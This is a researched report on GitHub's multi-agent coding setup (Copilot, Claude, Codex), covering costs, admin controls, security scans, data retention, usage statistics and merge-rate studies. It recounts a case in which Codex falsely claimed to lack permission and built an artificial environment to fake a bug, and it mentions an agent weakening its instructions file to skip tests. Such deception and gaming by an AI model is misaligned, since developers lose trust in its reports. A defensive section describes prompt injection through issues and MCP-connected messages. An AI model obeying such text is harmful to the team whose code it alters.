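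When GitHub billed by premium requests, a user who ran out could sometimes continue with a cheaper model. Now, when a user runs out of credits, GitHub blocks everything that uses them, leaving only code completions and suggested edits. Because GitHub checks each request, and an agent makes many requests in a session, a budget could presumably run out halfway through a task. A developer who runs three agents close to her limit might end up with three unfinished drafts instead of one finished fix. AI credit budgets don't limit Actions minutes, so a team with private repositories needs a separate budget for the minutes.

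### Paying Anthropic or OpenAI directly

GitHub says it sets credit charges by each model's "listed API rates". So once a developer has used up her Copilot allowance, the same tokens should cost about as much through Copilot as through an API account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

Individual plans can be cheaper within their monthly allowance. Pro includes $15 of model usage for $10, Pro+ includes $70 for $39, and Max includes $200 for $100. Because the allowance resets each month, a developer saves money only if her usage that month is worth more than the subscription price. If she uses 600 credits on Pro, she pays $10 for $6 of usage, though she also gets code completions. Business and Enterprise include credits worth exactly the price of a seat, and Copilot access includes none, so token prices give companies little reason to choose either route.

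Teams that pay the model companies directly may still have to pay GitHub for Actions minutes. Anthropic's integration uses them, but OpenAI's does not. GitHub's automated agent workflows also let teams use their own API key. Anthropic or OpenAI then bills the team for the model, but the jobs still use Actions minutes.

A developer who already has a Claude or ChatGPT subscription should check what it includes before buying more credits. Those subscriptions have their own usage limits, so she can't compare them with Copilot by token price. The simplest test is to run a few typical issues through each and see how much of the monthly allowance they use.

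## Who controls the agents, and what checks their code?

Claude and Codex are off in a company until its administrators turn them on. GitHub scans the code they write for three kinds of security problem, including leaked passwords and dangerous code, and the agents cannot merge that code themselves. The scans don't look for ordinary mistakes, so the team's tests and reviewers have to catch those.

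### The switches, from the enterprise down

A large company's GitHub account is called an enterprise, and it can contain several organisations, each with its own members and repositories. Suppose the web shop is one organisation in a retail group. Before a developer there can assign the postage bug to Claude, the settings have to allow it at three levels:

1. **Enterprise.** An enterprise owner, or an "AI manager" to whom the owner has delegated the job, opens the AI controls page and enables Claude under "Partner Agents".
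2. **Organisation.** The owner of the shop's organisation turns on the same agent on the Copilot cloud agent settings page.
3. **Repository.** Claude can then work wherever the organisation has enabled Copilot cloud agent. By default that means every repository, but the owner can exclude some.

An individual subscriber makes these choices herself. If a company adds her to its Copilot plan, GitHub cancels her individual plan, and the company's policies replace her choices.

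The three agents share a list of repositories, but each has its own on-off setting. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* warns that disabling Copilot cloud agent does not disable Claude or Codex. An administrator who wants to stop all agents after an incident therefore has to turn each one off separately.

GitHub is changing the default setting for Copilot's cloud agent. In July 2026, it kept the agent off for companies and on for individuals. In August, it announced that the agent would merge with Copilot's chat on the website and phone no earlier than 28 September, under a single policy that is on by default. GitHub also planned to turn on other released features that administrators had never configured. *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a guide from the consultancy Convective, gives 22 October as the starting date.

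That second change covers only features that have left preview, so it should not turn on Claude or Codex yet. But if GitHub releases them fully, a company that never chose a setting could find them switched on. An administrator who wants them off should explicitly choose that setting.

Most policies depend on the user's licence, not on which repository they are working in. A contractor who pays for her own Copilot Pro+ plan can therefore use Copilot's agent in an enterprise's repositories even if the enterprise has disabled it for employees. To prevent this, the enterprise can use a separate GitHub setting that blocks Copilot cloud agent in every repository it owns. GitHub mentions only Copilot for this setting, so the enterprise should also check that the contractor can't assign Claude or Codex.

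If a developer has licences from two organisations in the same enterprise, and one blocks a feature while the other allows it, GitHub normally applies the less restrictive policy, so the developer can use the feature.

### Agents on a developer's own machine

The GitHub settings that turn Claude and Codex on or off don't affect local sessions in VS Code. If a company blocks Claude on GitHub, its developers can still run it on the same code on their laptops. To block local sessions too, the company has to use VS Code's enterprise settings.

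GitHub exaggerates slightly when it writes that agents in VS Code are "not managed through GitHub at all". Since November 2025, administrators have been able to disable Copilot's agent mode in the editor, which is on by default (GitHub, 2025). Companies can also distribute a `managed-settings.json` file, which controls settings such as which plugins people may install and whether they can let an agent run every command without asking. The file applies to Copilot's programs, and GitHub does not present it as a way to control Claude or Codex.

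GitHub still enforces the rules on the shop's main branch when a developer tries to push or merge the postage fix, whether she wrote it herself or had Claude write it on her laptop.

### The identities of Claude and Codex

GitHub installs a GitHub App called `anthropic code agent` for Claude and one called `openai code agent` for Codex. A GitHub App gives software its own identity and permissions, so the agent doesn't have to act through the developer's account.

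GitHub leaves these two apps out of the list where administrators normally check permissions, and its guide doesn't state what their permissions are. The apps must at least be able to read code and issues, push to a branch, open a pull request and comment on it. Copilot's limits on repositories, branches and secrets probably apply to them too.

A company that has to approve each permission it grants to outside software may need to ask GitHub for the list before it enables either agent.

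### The audit log and the Agent Control Plane

The Agent Control Plane is the part of the enterprise settings where administrators manage agents and monitor their activity. GitHub introduced it in *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* (2025) and released it fully in February 2026.

The audit log records who did what on the account. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes fields that separate an agent's actions from a person's and name the person the agent was working for. If a developer called Dana starts an agent on the postage bug, a simplified entry might look like this:

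```
action:            agent_session.task
actor_is_agent:    true
user:              dana
agent_session_id:  4821
```

The event in the first line records that a session has started, finished or failed. A security team can use the number in the last line to find everything that happened in one session, such as commits and changes to the pull request.

Administrators can also browse the sessions themselves, by agent or by organisation. In March 2026, GitHub added filters for status, repository and user (*Discover and manage agent activity with new session filters*, 2026). An administrator could use these to find every failed session in the shop's repository, or to investigate why one employee started forty sessions in one morning.

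GitHub's guides give different figures for how far back the list goes, 24 hours in one and 28 days in another. Both are too short for investigating a problem discovered months later, so GitHub advises companies to stream the audit log to their own security monitoring system. It suggests alerts for changes to workflow files, attempts to bypass merge rules, and unusual numbers of sessions, which could mean someone has taken over an account.

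The audit log records events but not the agent's reasoning or the commands it ran, which are in the session log. GitHub recommends checking the session log from time to time for repositories that hold secrets or control servers.

### The automatic security checks

GitHub's automatic security checks have covered Copilot's agent since October 2025. For the first four months of the preview, they did not cover Claude or Codex, so the postage fix was checked only if Copilot wrote it. In June 2026, GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* extended the checks to Claude and Codex.

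| Check | What it looks for | Example in the shop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Patterns in code that create security holes | A search box that passes a customer's text straight into a database command | Code that is secure but does the wrong thing |
| Secret scanning | API keys, tokens and other secrets | A courier's API key that the agent copied into a test | A password that looks like ordinary text |
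| Dependency check | Newly added packages with a malware warning or a serious known flaw | An address-formatting package that someone has reported as malware | Packages the shop already used, less serious flaws, and flaws nobody has reported |

The dependency check compares new packages with the GitHub Advisory Database, a public list of known problems. It looks only for malware and for flaws rated High or Critical on CVSS, a standard severity scale.

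When a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request. It might remove an exposed key or choose another package. GitHub doesn't say what happens if the agent fails, so a finished pull request doesn't prove that the scan was clean. If a real key was committed, the team should also replace it, because Git keeps the earlier version of the file.

The checks are on by default and don't require GitHub's paid security product, Advanced Security. They follow the repository's Copilot settings, so turning off CodeQL for Copilot also turns it off for Claude and Codex.

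GitHub reports that the checks on Copilot's code prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" between October and June. That is surprisingly few, given that GitHub also says agents are among the top contributors of pull requests in many organisations. Copilot may rarely make the kinds of mistake these tools are designed to detect, or the tools may miss most of them. Nobody outside GitHub can tell without the number of pull requests or a separate review of the code that passed.

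The checks would not have helped with the postage bug, because shipping an order of exactly ten kilograms for free loses the shop money but isn't a security hole. All three invented fixes compared earlier, including the one that left the checkout and the warehouse labels with different rules, could pass every scan.

### Rules for merging

Agents submit their work as drafts, and by default, the repository's automated jobs run on Copilot's pull requests only after a person approves. GitHub considers these built-in protections "not sufficient on their own" and advises companies to add more rules.

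The main tool is a ruleset, a list of conditions that GitHub enforces on a branch. For its main branch, the shop could require passing tests, a code scan without serious findings, and approval from someone other than the developer who gave the agent the task. GitHub says rulesets apply to Copilot just as they do to human developers. They should also apply to Claude and Codex, since a ruleset protects the branch no matter who wrote the change.

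Some files deserve stricter rules than others. A `CODEOWNERS` file tells GitHub which people are responsible for which parts of a project:

```
/AGENTS.md       @shop/lead-developers
/CLAUDE.md       @shop/lead-developers
/.github/        @shop/lead-developers
/src/postage/    @shop/checkout-team
```

If the shop also turns on "Require review from Code Owners", nobody can merge a change to these files without the named team's approval. The instruction files are on the list because one altered line in them can affect every later session. For example, an agent that adds "skip the slow tests" to `AGENTS.md` while fixing the postage bug does more damage than if it had got the postage wrong.

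If a developer assigns a task to Copilot, her approval of the pull request doesn't count toward the required approvals. GitHub has documented this rule only for Copilot. A team can test whether it also covers Claude by having a developer ask Claude to fix a typo and then try to approve the pull request herself. If her approval counts, the team could require two approvals.

Rules can also block an agent by accident. Copilot can sign its commits, but GitHub warns that it may not be able to follow other rules about commit details. A team that requires every commit message to begin with a ticket number, for example, should try each agent on a small task before relying on it.

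### Copilot code review as a first pass

Copilot code review can comment on a draft before a colleague reviews it. A developer can request a review, or an administrator can set up a ruleset that requests one automatically. Copilot reads the changed lines, the pull request's title and description, and the team's instructions. It comments on particular lines, sometimes with a correction that the developer can apply in a couple of clicks. In November, GitHub announced secret detection for these reviews.

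GitHub warns that the automated reviewer may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes. It may also report problems that don't exist or suggest corrections that are wrong or insecure. GitHub tells teams to use it in addition to human review, not as a replacement.

For the postage fix, it might well detect a missing test at exactly ten kilograms. It is less likely to have a record of the team agreeing on the limit two years ago in a discussion about courier contracts.

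GitHub, not the developer, chooses the model for a code review. It may use one that the developer's company has not enabled in its model settings, which matters to companies that have approved particular models for legal reasons. The reviewer could also be running the same model as the agent that wrote the code, and might overlook the same things.

### Text that misleads an agent

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in an issue or comment as if it were an instruction from the developer. Deliberately exploiting this weakness is called prompt injection. It is a particular concern in public repositories, where anyone can open an issue.

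Several of the restrictions on Copilot also protect against this, and GitHub says in general terms that they apply to Claude and Codex too. The agent responds only to people with write access, and GitHub filters out hidden characters. If visible text still misleads the agent, the firewall, the restriction to a single branch, the lack of access to most secrets and the wait before automated jobs run limit the damage.

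The write-access rule stops a stranger from starting an agent, but a developer can still assign an agent an issue that a stranger wrote. The developer should read the whole issue and its comments before assigning it. If she doesn't know the person who reported the bug, she can write a new issue in her own words and assign that one.

GitHub does not allow Copilot automations in public repositories. It doesn't explain why, but the restriction makes sense because an automation can start the agent on a new issue before anyone has read it.

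Attackers can also reach an agent through outside tools. If the shop connects its customer-support system through an MCP server, the agent may read messages from anyone who has written to the shop. Companies can limit Copilot CLI and editors to a list of approved servers, but that list does not apply to agents in the cloud, so the team has to check the servers configured for them in each repository.

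Running three agents doesn't protect against a misleading issue, because all three read the same text. If they all make the same odd change, that text may be the cause.

### Where the code goes and who keeps it

To work on the postage bug, an agent has to send parts of the shop's code to whoever runs the model. In July, GitHub listed OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud as hosts for the OpenAI models. Anthropic, Amazon and Google host the Claude models. GitHub's agreements with these companies forbid them from training models on the data.

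GitHub also has zero data retention agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which the two companies do not store prompts or answers. The Anthropic agreement has exceptions for some preview features, including tool search, which helps a model find the right tool among many. GitHub doesn't specify whether the Claude agent uses any of these features. A company with strict data retention rules should ask GitHub, since Anthropic's harness may work differently from Copilot's.

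The Fable models are a larger exception. GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot on 9 November, on the condition that Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs. Anthropic uses them to run classifiers that detect harmful use, not for training. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets the retention period at 30 days for its most capable models, on every platform that offers them. A developer therefore can't avoid the condition by using her own Anthropic API key in VS Code.

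In *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, Hale (2026) reported in June that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had restricted its employees' use of the earlier Fable 5 because of the retention rules. Customers with confidential code have reason to be at least as careful.

On company plans, Fable 5.2 is off until an administrator accepts its retention condition by enabling the model. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) confirms that models requiring retention stay off even if a company turns on new models automatically. GitHub mentions no administrator switch for Pro+ and Max, so subscribers should read the condition before selecting the model.

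Some large customers can use the Fable models without data retention until the end of 2026. After that, they will need Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring system that will let eligible customers keep the data in storage they control, encrypted with their own keys.

The Claude agent on GitHub probably doesn't offer Fable 5.2. Its model list from 24 June had no Fable model, although Fable 5 was already out. GitHub's November announcement lists Copilot's coding agent, but not the Claude agent, among the places where subscribers can use Fable 5.2. A developer who wants Fable 5.2 to fix the postage bug in the cloud can select Copilot and then the model.

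GitHub keeps its own copy of a conversation even when the model company retains nothing. It already stored cloud agent sessions for the life of the account. Under the changes planned for the autumn, it would do the same with Copilot chats on its website, which it used to delete after 28 days.

Companies that need their data to stay in one region can restrict Copilot to models hosted in the United States or the European Union. GitHub then hides any model that is not available in the chosen region, so developers may have fewer models to compare.

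## How have developers used the agents, and what did they report?

Agents now start a large share of the pull requests on GitHub, but nobody appears to have published how often developers use them side by side. GitHub has not said how many sessions Claude and Codex run under Copilot subscriptions, or how often developers assign one issue to several agents. The few first-hand reports from people who tried side-by-side use on GitHub are short. Developers have written much more about using the same agents from a terminal.

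### How many pull requests agents start

In September 2026, more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March, according to *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's yearly report on its platform. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, puts the September total at 110 million, about six times the number in March.

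GitHub dates the acceleration to around June, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). It mentions better models, better tools and more use of cloud agents, but doesn't say which mattered most. GitHub also began charging for Copilot sessions by the token in June, so the new prices evidently didn't stop the overall growth.

The count covers every agent that GitHub can detect, including those unrelated to Copilot. GitHub treats it as a minimum because some agents leave no trace. The count also includes drafts, whether or not anyone merges them. A developer who gives the postage bug to three agents and merges one draft adds three pull requests to the total for one fix to the shop. At GitHub's Universe conference in October, Microsoft executive Jay Parikh said that "completed work, not more code" is what matters, but Octoverse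 doesn't measure completed work.

An outside count does separate the agents. Amplifying (2026) tracks pull requests that carry an agent's mark, and gives these daily averages for a period starting on 11 May 2026:

| Agent | Per weekday | Per weekend day | Weekend change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 90,516 | 91,705 | +1.3% |
| Codex (estimate) | 28,227 | 26,197 | -7.2% |
| Cursor | 10,599 | 9,418 | -11.1% |
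| Jules | 5,071 | 4,992 | -1.6% |
| Copilot | 2,708 | 2,110 | -22.1% |
| Devin | 1,348 | 1,198 | -11.1% |

These add up to roughly four million pull requests a month, a small fraction of GitHub's 110 million, so Amplifying must be missing most agent activity, perhaps because it can't see private repositories. That would lower Copilot's count in particular if companies are its main users, as the weekend drop suggests. Still, the gap between Claude Code and Copilot is so wide that Claude Code is probably well ahead in public projects.

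The table has no row for Claude or Codex running under a Copilot subscription. Amplifying may miss those pull requests or count them under Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, so its numbers don't measure how popular Agent HQ is.

### Early reactions to Claude and Codex on GitHub

GitHub invited users to share feedback in a community discussion when it opened the preview in February. Some wrote that they had enabled an agent but couldn't find it. Someone also reported that the agents' machines started from different images (the operating system and programs that come ready-made on a new machine). If the images do differ, one agent may lack a program that the others have, which would make a comparison unfair.

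One user reported that Claude followed `AGENTS.md` better than Copilot did. This is a little surprising, because VS Code's documentation lists `AGENTS.md` for Copilot but only `CLAUDE.md` for Claude. The project may have had a `CLAUDE.md` that included `AGENTS.md`, or Claude may have found `AGENTS.md` while reading the repository. The report is one person's impression, but a team can test it by adding a harmless rule to `AGENTS.md` and giving both agents the same small task.

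The comments on Product Hunt, a site where people present and discuss new products, are friendly, but only two clearly describe using the agents. One user assigned a bug fix, went to a meeting and came back to a pull request that was ready for review. The other liked being able to switch between Copilot, Claude and Codex, and thought they were good at different things, but said that some tasks got stuck or needed a lot of help. Neither user said which agent did what, or whether the fixes were correct.

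Another commenter asked whether Claude could review a change and Codex then fix it. Developers can do this by mentioning the agents in turn on a pull request. Someone else wanted to compare outputs side by side, and VS Code has since added tools for that. These comments suggest that people wanted to combine the agents from the start, but they don't show how many went on to do it.

### Accounts from people who use several agents

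The more detailed accounts mostly concern the agents' command-line versions. *Running GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex in VS Code dev containers* (Thornton, 2026) describes the setup closest to the one GitHub sells. Thornton, who blogs about Microsoft's cloud and GitHub, put all three tools in one local Dev Container, which gives the agents the same project tools and lets Thornton control what they can access. Sharing the same tools makes a comparison fairer, but the post is a set-up guide and doesn't compare the agents' code.

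Thornton starts the agents from a terminal inside the container. Developers who work this way have to organise any comparison themselves, because VS Code's Compare Models feature doesn't work in these containers.

In March, a Microsoft (2026) blogger described using Claude Code and Copilot CLI together for different jobs. The blogger preferred Claude Code for sessions of several hours in which the agent plans, builds and tests without help, and for its hooks, which run a developer's own checks before and after the agent uses a tool. One advantage of Copilot CLI was its choice of models from different companies. This advice is based on regular use, but it comes from the company that owns Copilot, and both tools have changed a good deal since March.

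The hosts of the Microsoft Cloud IT Pro Podcast (2026) were also using both Claude and Copilot in their daily work by 9 February, five days after GitHub launched the Claude agent. For people like them, who already had both tools in the terminal, the new subscription option mainly added a way to run Claude on GitHub's servers.

The most instructive story is about a single agent. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, asked Codex to find the commit that had introduced a bug in a user interface. The model was an old one, perhaps GPT-5.0 or 5.1. It went like this:

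1. Codex named a commit from outside the range of dates that Luu had given it. After a correction, it named one or two more that were obviously wrong.
2. It then named a plausible commit and reported that a test had confirmed it.
3. Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex replied that it lacked permission, which was false, and offered a video from a simpler browser set-up.
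4. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu was still suspicious, tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the bug.

The next commit Codex suggested was the right one, and Luu still thought the whole exercise saved a lot of time. Luu later used agents much more.

A second agent might have named a different commit and made Luu doubt the first answer sooner. Or it could have agreed with the first, and a developer in a hurry might have taken that as confirmation. Luu found the truth by running the real program, and a developer comparing three drafts has to do the same.

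Some practitioners have compared agents or models more systematically. At Insight Tech APAC (2026), a blogger who had tested Claude Code and Copilot measured the cost of getting a feature merged. Repeating the test in July with a new group of leading models did not lower that cost. The blogger's most useful finding was about the review steps around the models. This fits the earlier postage bug calculation, in which a few minutes of a developer's time cost more than the agents did.

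*Can AI deploy your entire EUC infrastructure?* (Jeffries and Ververs-Bijkerk, 2026) tested eight named models, plus the automatic model selection in the code editor Cursor, on deploying the systems that provide office workers with their desktops and applications. It scored how well each model followed a set of rules. Such a test can help a developer choose a model, but it is less useful for choosing between the Claude agent and a Claude model in Copilot, because those differ in their harness.

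### Which tools developers prefer

Surveys from early 2026 suggest why GitHub wanted Claude in its subscription. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer surveyed its subscribers about AI tools in January and February, and more than 900 answered. Claude Code was the most widely used tool among them (The Pragmatic Engineer, *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026*, 2026). In the newsletter's 2024 survey, Copilot and ChatGPT received more mentions than all other tools combined (Orosz, *Deepdive*, 2026).

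According to a summary of the survey on the website COR Summit (2026), 46% of respondents chose Claude Code as the tool they loved most, 19% chose Cursor and 9% chose Copilot. Three quarters of respondents used AI for at least half of their work.

The results depended heavily on company size. COR Summit (2026) reports Claude Code's share as 75% at small startups, while at companies with more than 10,000 employees Copilot was more common, at 56%. It attributes this to existing contracts and slow purchasing. If that's right, Agent HQ should appeal most to engineers at large companies who want to use Claude but whose employer already pays for Copilot.

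The sample is probably skewed toward people who are keener on new tools than the average programmer, since respondents subscribe to a software engineering newsletter and spent 10 to 15 minutes on a questionnaire about AI. The Pragmatic Engineer also made most of the questions optional. In the survey's introduction, it asked broadly how engineers use AI tools and which ones have "stuck around", rather than which tool produces better code.

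The Claude agent arrived on GitHub while the survey was running, so few respondents can have used it for long. Nearly all of the 9% who loved Copilot most were judging a version that didn't yet include Claude or Codex as agents.

For programmers in general, the better survey is the one JetBrains (2026) ran in January with over 10,000 professional developers, in eight languages. It separates tools that people use at work from tools they only try in personal projects. JetBrains sells its own coding agent, Junie, so it too has a stake in the market. Neither survey seems to have included a question about whether developers give the same task to several agents.

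### The August outages

GitHub had trouble keeping up with its growth in 2026. On 17 August, an outage of 7 hours and 47 minutes disrupted the website, sign-in, pull requests, issues, Actions and Copilot. At the worst point, about 20% of website and API requests failed, as did about half of some kinds of download, according to GitHub (2026).

The company's technical report, by GitHub (2026), traces the failure through these stages:

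1. Traffic reached a new peak. In one data centre, a helper program that passes requests between GitHub's services hit its limit, and GitHub's systems failed to add capacity.
2. Requests piled up until several load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, ran out of network connections.
3. This slowed the system that checks users' identities, and the many services that rely on it began to fail.
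4. A bug made client programs retry too often. The extra requests delayed the recovery of the service that issues Copilot's access tokens.

In GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), chief technology officer Vlad Fedorov called the outage a capacity failure. He wrote that monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April, and blamed neither coding agents nor Agent HQ. Agents probably account for a good part of that growth, because they start so many pull requests. But nobody has shown that Claude and Codex sessions under Copilot made a noticeable difference, let alone that assigning the same issue three times did.

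GitHub's commit figures are also hard to compare. Octoverse gives 12.9 billion commits for the year to September 2025. Claw Times (2026) reports that GitHub's Kyle Daigle, earlier in 2026, gave 1 billion for 2025. The two figures must be based on different counts, so the 14-fold increase in one year that Claw Times claims using Daigle's figure is probably much too high.

Four smaller incidents that month affected people who use agents in different ways:

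| Date | What failed | What it meant for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Many Actions jobs, for up to 10 hours and 42 minutes | Cloud agents need Actions, so new sessions may not have started |
| 20 August | Status updates for Copilot cloud agent, at 54 or more organisations | Tasks finished, but results appeared late |
| 26 August | Actions jobs, for nearly three hours | Copilot code reviews were affected |
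| 27 August | More than half of requests to the Kimi K3 model, at the peak | Switching to another model worked |

Having several models helps when one provider has a problem, as on 27 August, but not when GitHub itself fails, because the Copilot, Claude and Codex cloud agents all run on GitHub's machines. Three sessions assigned on 17 August could have failed together. A developer running Claude on her own machine with her own Anthropic key had a better chance of continuing, though she might have had to wait to push the result.

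### More for maintainers to review

People who maintain open-source projects were complaining about AI-written contributions before Claude and Codex joined Copilot. In February, GitHub described a growing gap between the numbers of contributors and maintainers, which low-quality generated pull requests, or "AI slop", made worse. *GitHub's 36M New Developers in 2025 Signals Open Source Growing Pains Ahead* (Hiller, 2026) reports that GitHub gained 36 million developers in 2025.

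Across a million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026). The ratio of rejections to acceptances fell over the same period, so the contributions may not be getting worse, though maintainers still have to read the good ones.

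Agents' pull requests also tend to be a little broader. Rojas cites GitHub's finding that about 87% of them change more than one file, compared with 79% of pull requests in which GitHub detected no agent. The difference is modest for any one review, and the number of drafts is likely to be a bigger burden on reviewers.

Agent HQ adds to this burden mainly when a team chooses it. People without write access probably can't fill a project with drafts by assigning its issues to all three agents, but they can presumably run the agents on their own copy and submit the results. A considerate contributor who does this would compare the attempts there, test the best one and submit only that.

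## Which agent does better work, and does running several help?

No study shows which of the three agents now writes the best code on GitHub. Research on real pull requests mostly covers agents from 2025, and their ranking depends on how researchers measure them. There is better evidence that several attempts solve more problems than one, but a developer gets the full benefit only if she can recognise which attempt works.

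### How often developers merge the agents' work

Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin, up to 22 June 2025. Codex opened 90% of them. *AIDev* (2026) expanded the dataset to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

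Li and colleagues compared 7,122 agent pull requests with 6,628 human ones, all from projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Developers merged 77% of the human pull requests and a smaller share of every agent's.

Later papers drew different samples from the same source. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates across several types of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) is limited to 7,156 closed pull requests that received a review or comment from someone other than their creator. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) follows 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python projects until November 2025.

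| Study and method | Codex | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, including open pull requests | 65.3% | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| *A Task-Level Evaluation*, average | 83% | 66% | 45% |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, reviewed and closed | 77.9% | 71.9% | 68.0% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, closed | 90.0% | 75.8% | 69.4% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, adjusted for repository | 73.5% | 84.3% | 59.6% |

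Codex has the highest rate in four of the five rows, and Copilot has the lowest in all of them. The last row is adjusted to estimate how each agent would do in a typical repository, and there Claude Code is ahead of Codex. But that gap could be due to chance, and the sample has only 219 pull requests from Claude Code, compared with 6,057 from Codex.

Copilot's merge rate varies so much partly because many of its pull requests are undecided. In Li and colleagues' sample, developers had neither merged nor rejected about 30% of them, presumably because they were still open. Excluding undecided pull requests raises Copilot's rate from 38% to 54%, but Codex's only from 65% to 75%.

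Merge rates also depend on the type of task. Li and colleagues found that developers merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of those written by people. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests but only 10% of Copilot's, and 42% of Copilot's were bug fixes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found high merge rates for typo fixes, documentation and build settings, and lower ones for work that requires more understanding of the project. Doing more easy tasks can't explain Codex's whole lead, though, because *A Task-Level Evaluation* ranks it first in most types of task.

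### Why these rates do not rank the agents

Developers choose which agent gets which job, so an agent's merge rate partly reflects the developers and their projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, estimated that differences between repositories made up about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to be merged or closed, after accounting for the agent and the type of change. Only 8.3% of the 2,807 repositories received pull requests from more than one of the five agents, so direct comparisons within a project are rare.

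How a pull request begins also affects the count. Copilot opens a draft when it starts work, so a failed attempt usually leaves a rejected pull request. A developer who runs Claude Code on her own machine can discard a bad attempt before opening a pull request, so it never enters the data. This may be common, since 58% of the merged pull requests in Russo's data were merged within six minutes of opening, which suggests that the developer had often already decided to merge them. Under a Copilot subscription, Codex also opens its draft at the start, so its old merge rate is a poor predictor of its results there.

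The data in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* is also uneven and dated. It covers 32 active weeks for Devin but only 11 for Copilot and 12 for Codex, and all the agents have changed models several times since then.

No published study appears to single out Claude and Codex sessions run through Agent HQ. The AIDev studies stop in November 2025 at the latest, three months before GitHub added the two agents. They also don't show how often developers have agents compete on the same task. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 40% of repositories had at least two agent pull requests open at the same time, but those pull requests could have been for different tasks.

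The closest evidence concerns Copilot alone. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 closed pull requests from August to November 2025 that began with an assigned issue. Developers merged 69% of them. In a close reading of 20 pull requests, the researchers saw developers assign the same issue to Copilot several times to explore solutions. GitHub now recommends doing this with several agents. The researchers don't report whether repeating the assignment led to a better final result.

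Developers in that study asked Copilot for further work on 42% of the pull requests and merged 78% of those, compared with 62% of the rest. These requests may have improved the code, but developers may also have made them mainly on drafts that already looked promising.

### Review time and later defects

Li and colleagues found that the median time to merge an accepted pull request was 18 minutes for Codex, 3.9 hours for people, 6.9 hours for Claude Code and 17.2 hours for Copilot. A fast merge could mean that the code was clearly right or that nobody read it closely.

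Pull request size explains some of the wait for review. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests and found that those from Claude Code waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Claude Code's pull requests were also larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, compared with 76 for Copilot and 63 for Codex.

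Kraishan also looked for reverts, commits that undo an earlier change, in the 90 days after a merge:

| Who wrote the pull request | Merged pull requests checked | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| People | Human baseline | 11.5% |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |

Only Codex's rate differs clearly from the human one. The method is also rough. It takes the file that the pull request changed most and searches the messages of later commits to that file for mentions of a revert. It therefore misses rewrites whose commit messages don't mention a revert, and it could presumably count the reversal of somebody else's change to the same file.

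Larger pull requests also contain more mistakes. Kraishan found code patterns that can signal a security problem in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, 4.6% of people's and 2.5% of Codex's. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a separate analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes, found that the differences between agents largely disappeared after adjusting for the number of changed lines.

Researchers disagree on whether agents' code causes more problems than people's after it is merged. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people and found that agents introduced bugs about as often as people, or less often. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) covers 182 repositories and reports that agents' code needed more corrective maintenance and introduced more security weaknesses than people's.

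Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how easily such results can change. They followed 854,139 added lines in 215 repositories and analysed them in 88 ways, for example by counting lines or whole pull requests. When they applied the methods of five published studies to the same lines, altering a single choice changed each study's result. One fairly stable finding was that code from developer-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code before someone changed it. That is mildly reassuring about Copilot, but code can also survive because nobody has worked on that part of the project.

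### Benchmark results for complete agents

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, so differences between users and projects don't affect the comparison. It should also test each model together with its harness, since a developer on GitHub gets both.

The most recent result comes from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a public leaderboard for hard terminal tasks. On 17 November 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot Fusion Max, which picks its own models, had completed 71.2% of the tasks, 5.4 percentage points more than Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. The announcement doesn't name the harness that ran the two Claude models or give a score for Codex.

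Earlier tests of complete agents have different winners:

- **March 2026:** Claude Code repaired the most security flaws in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026).
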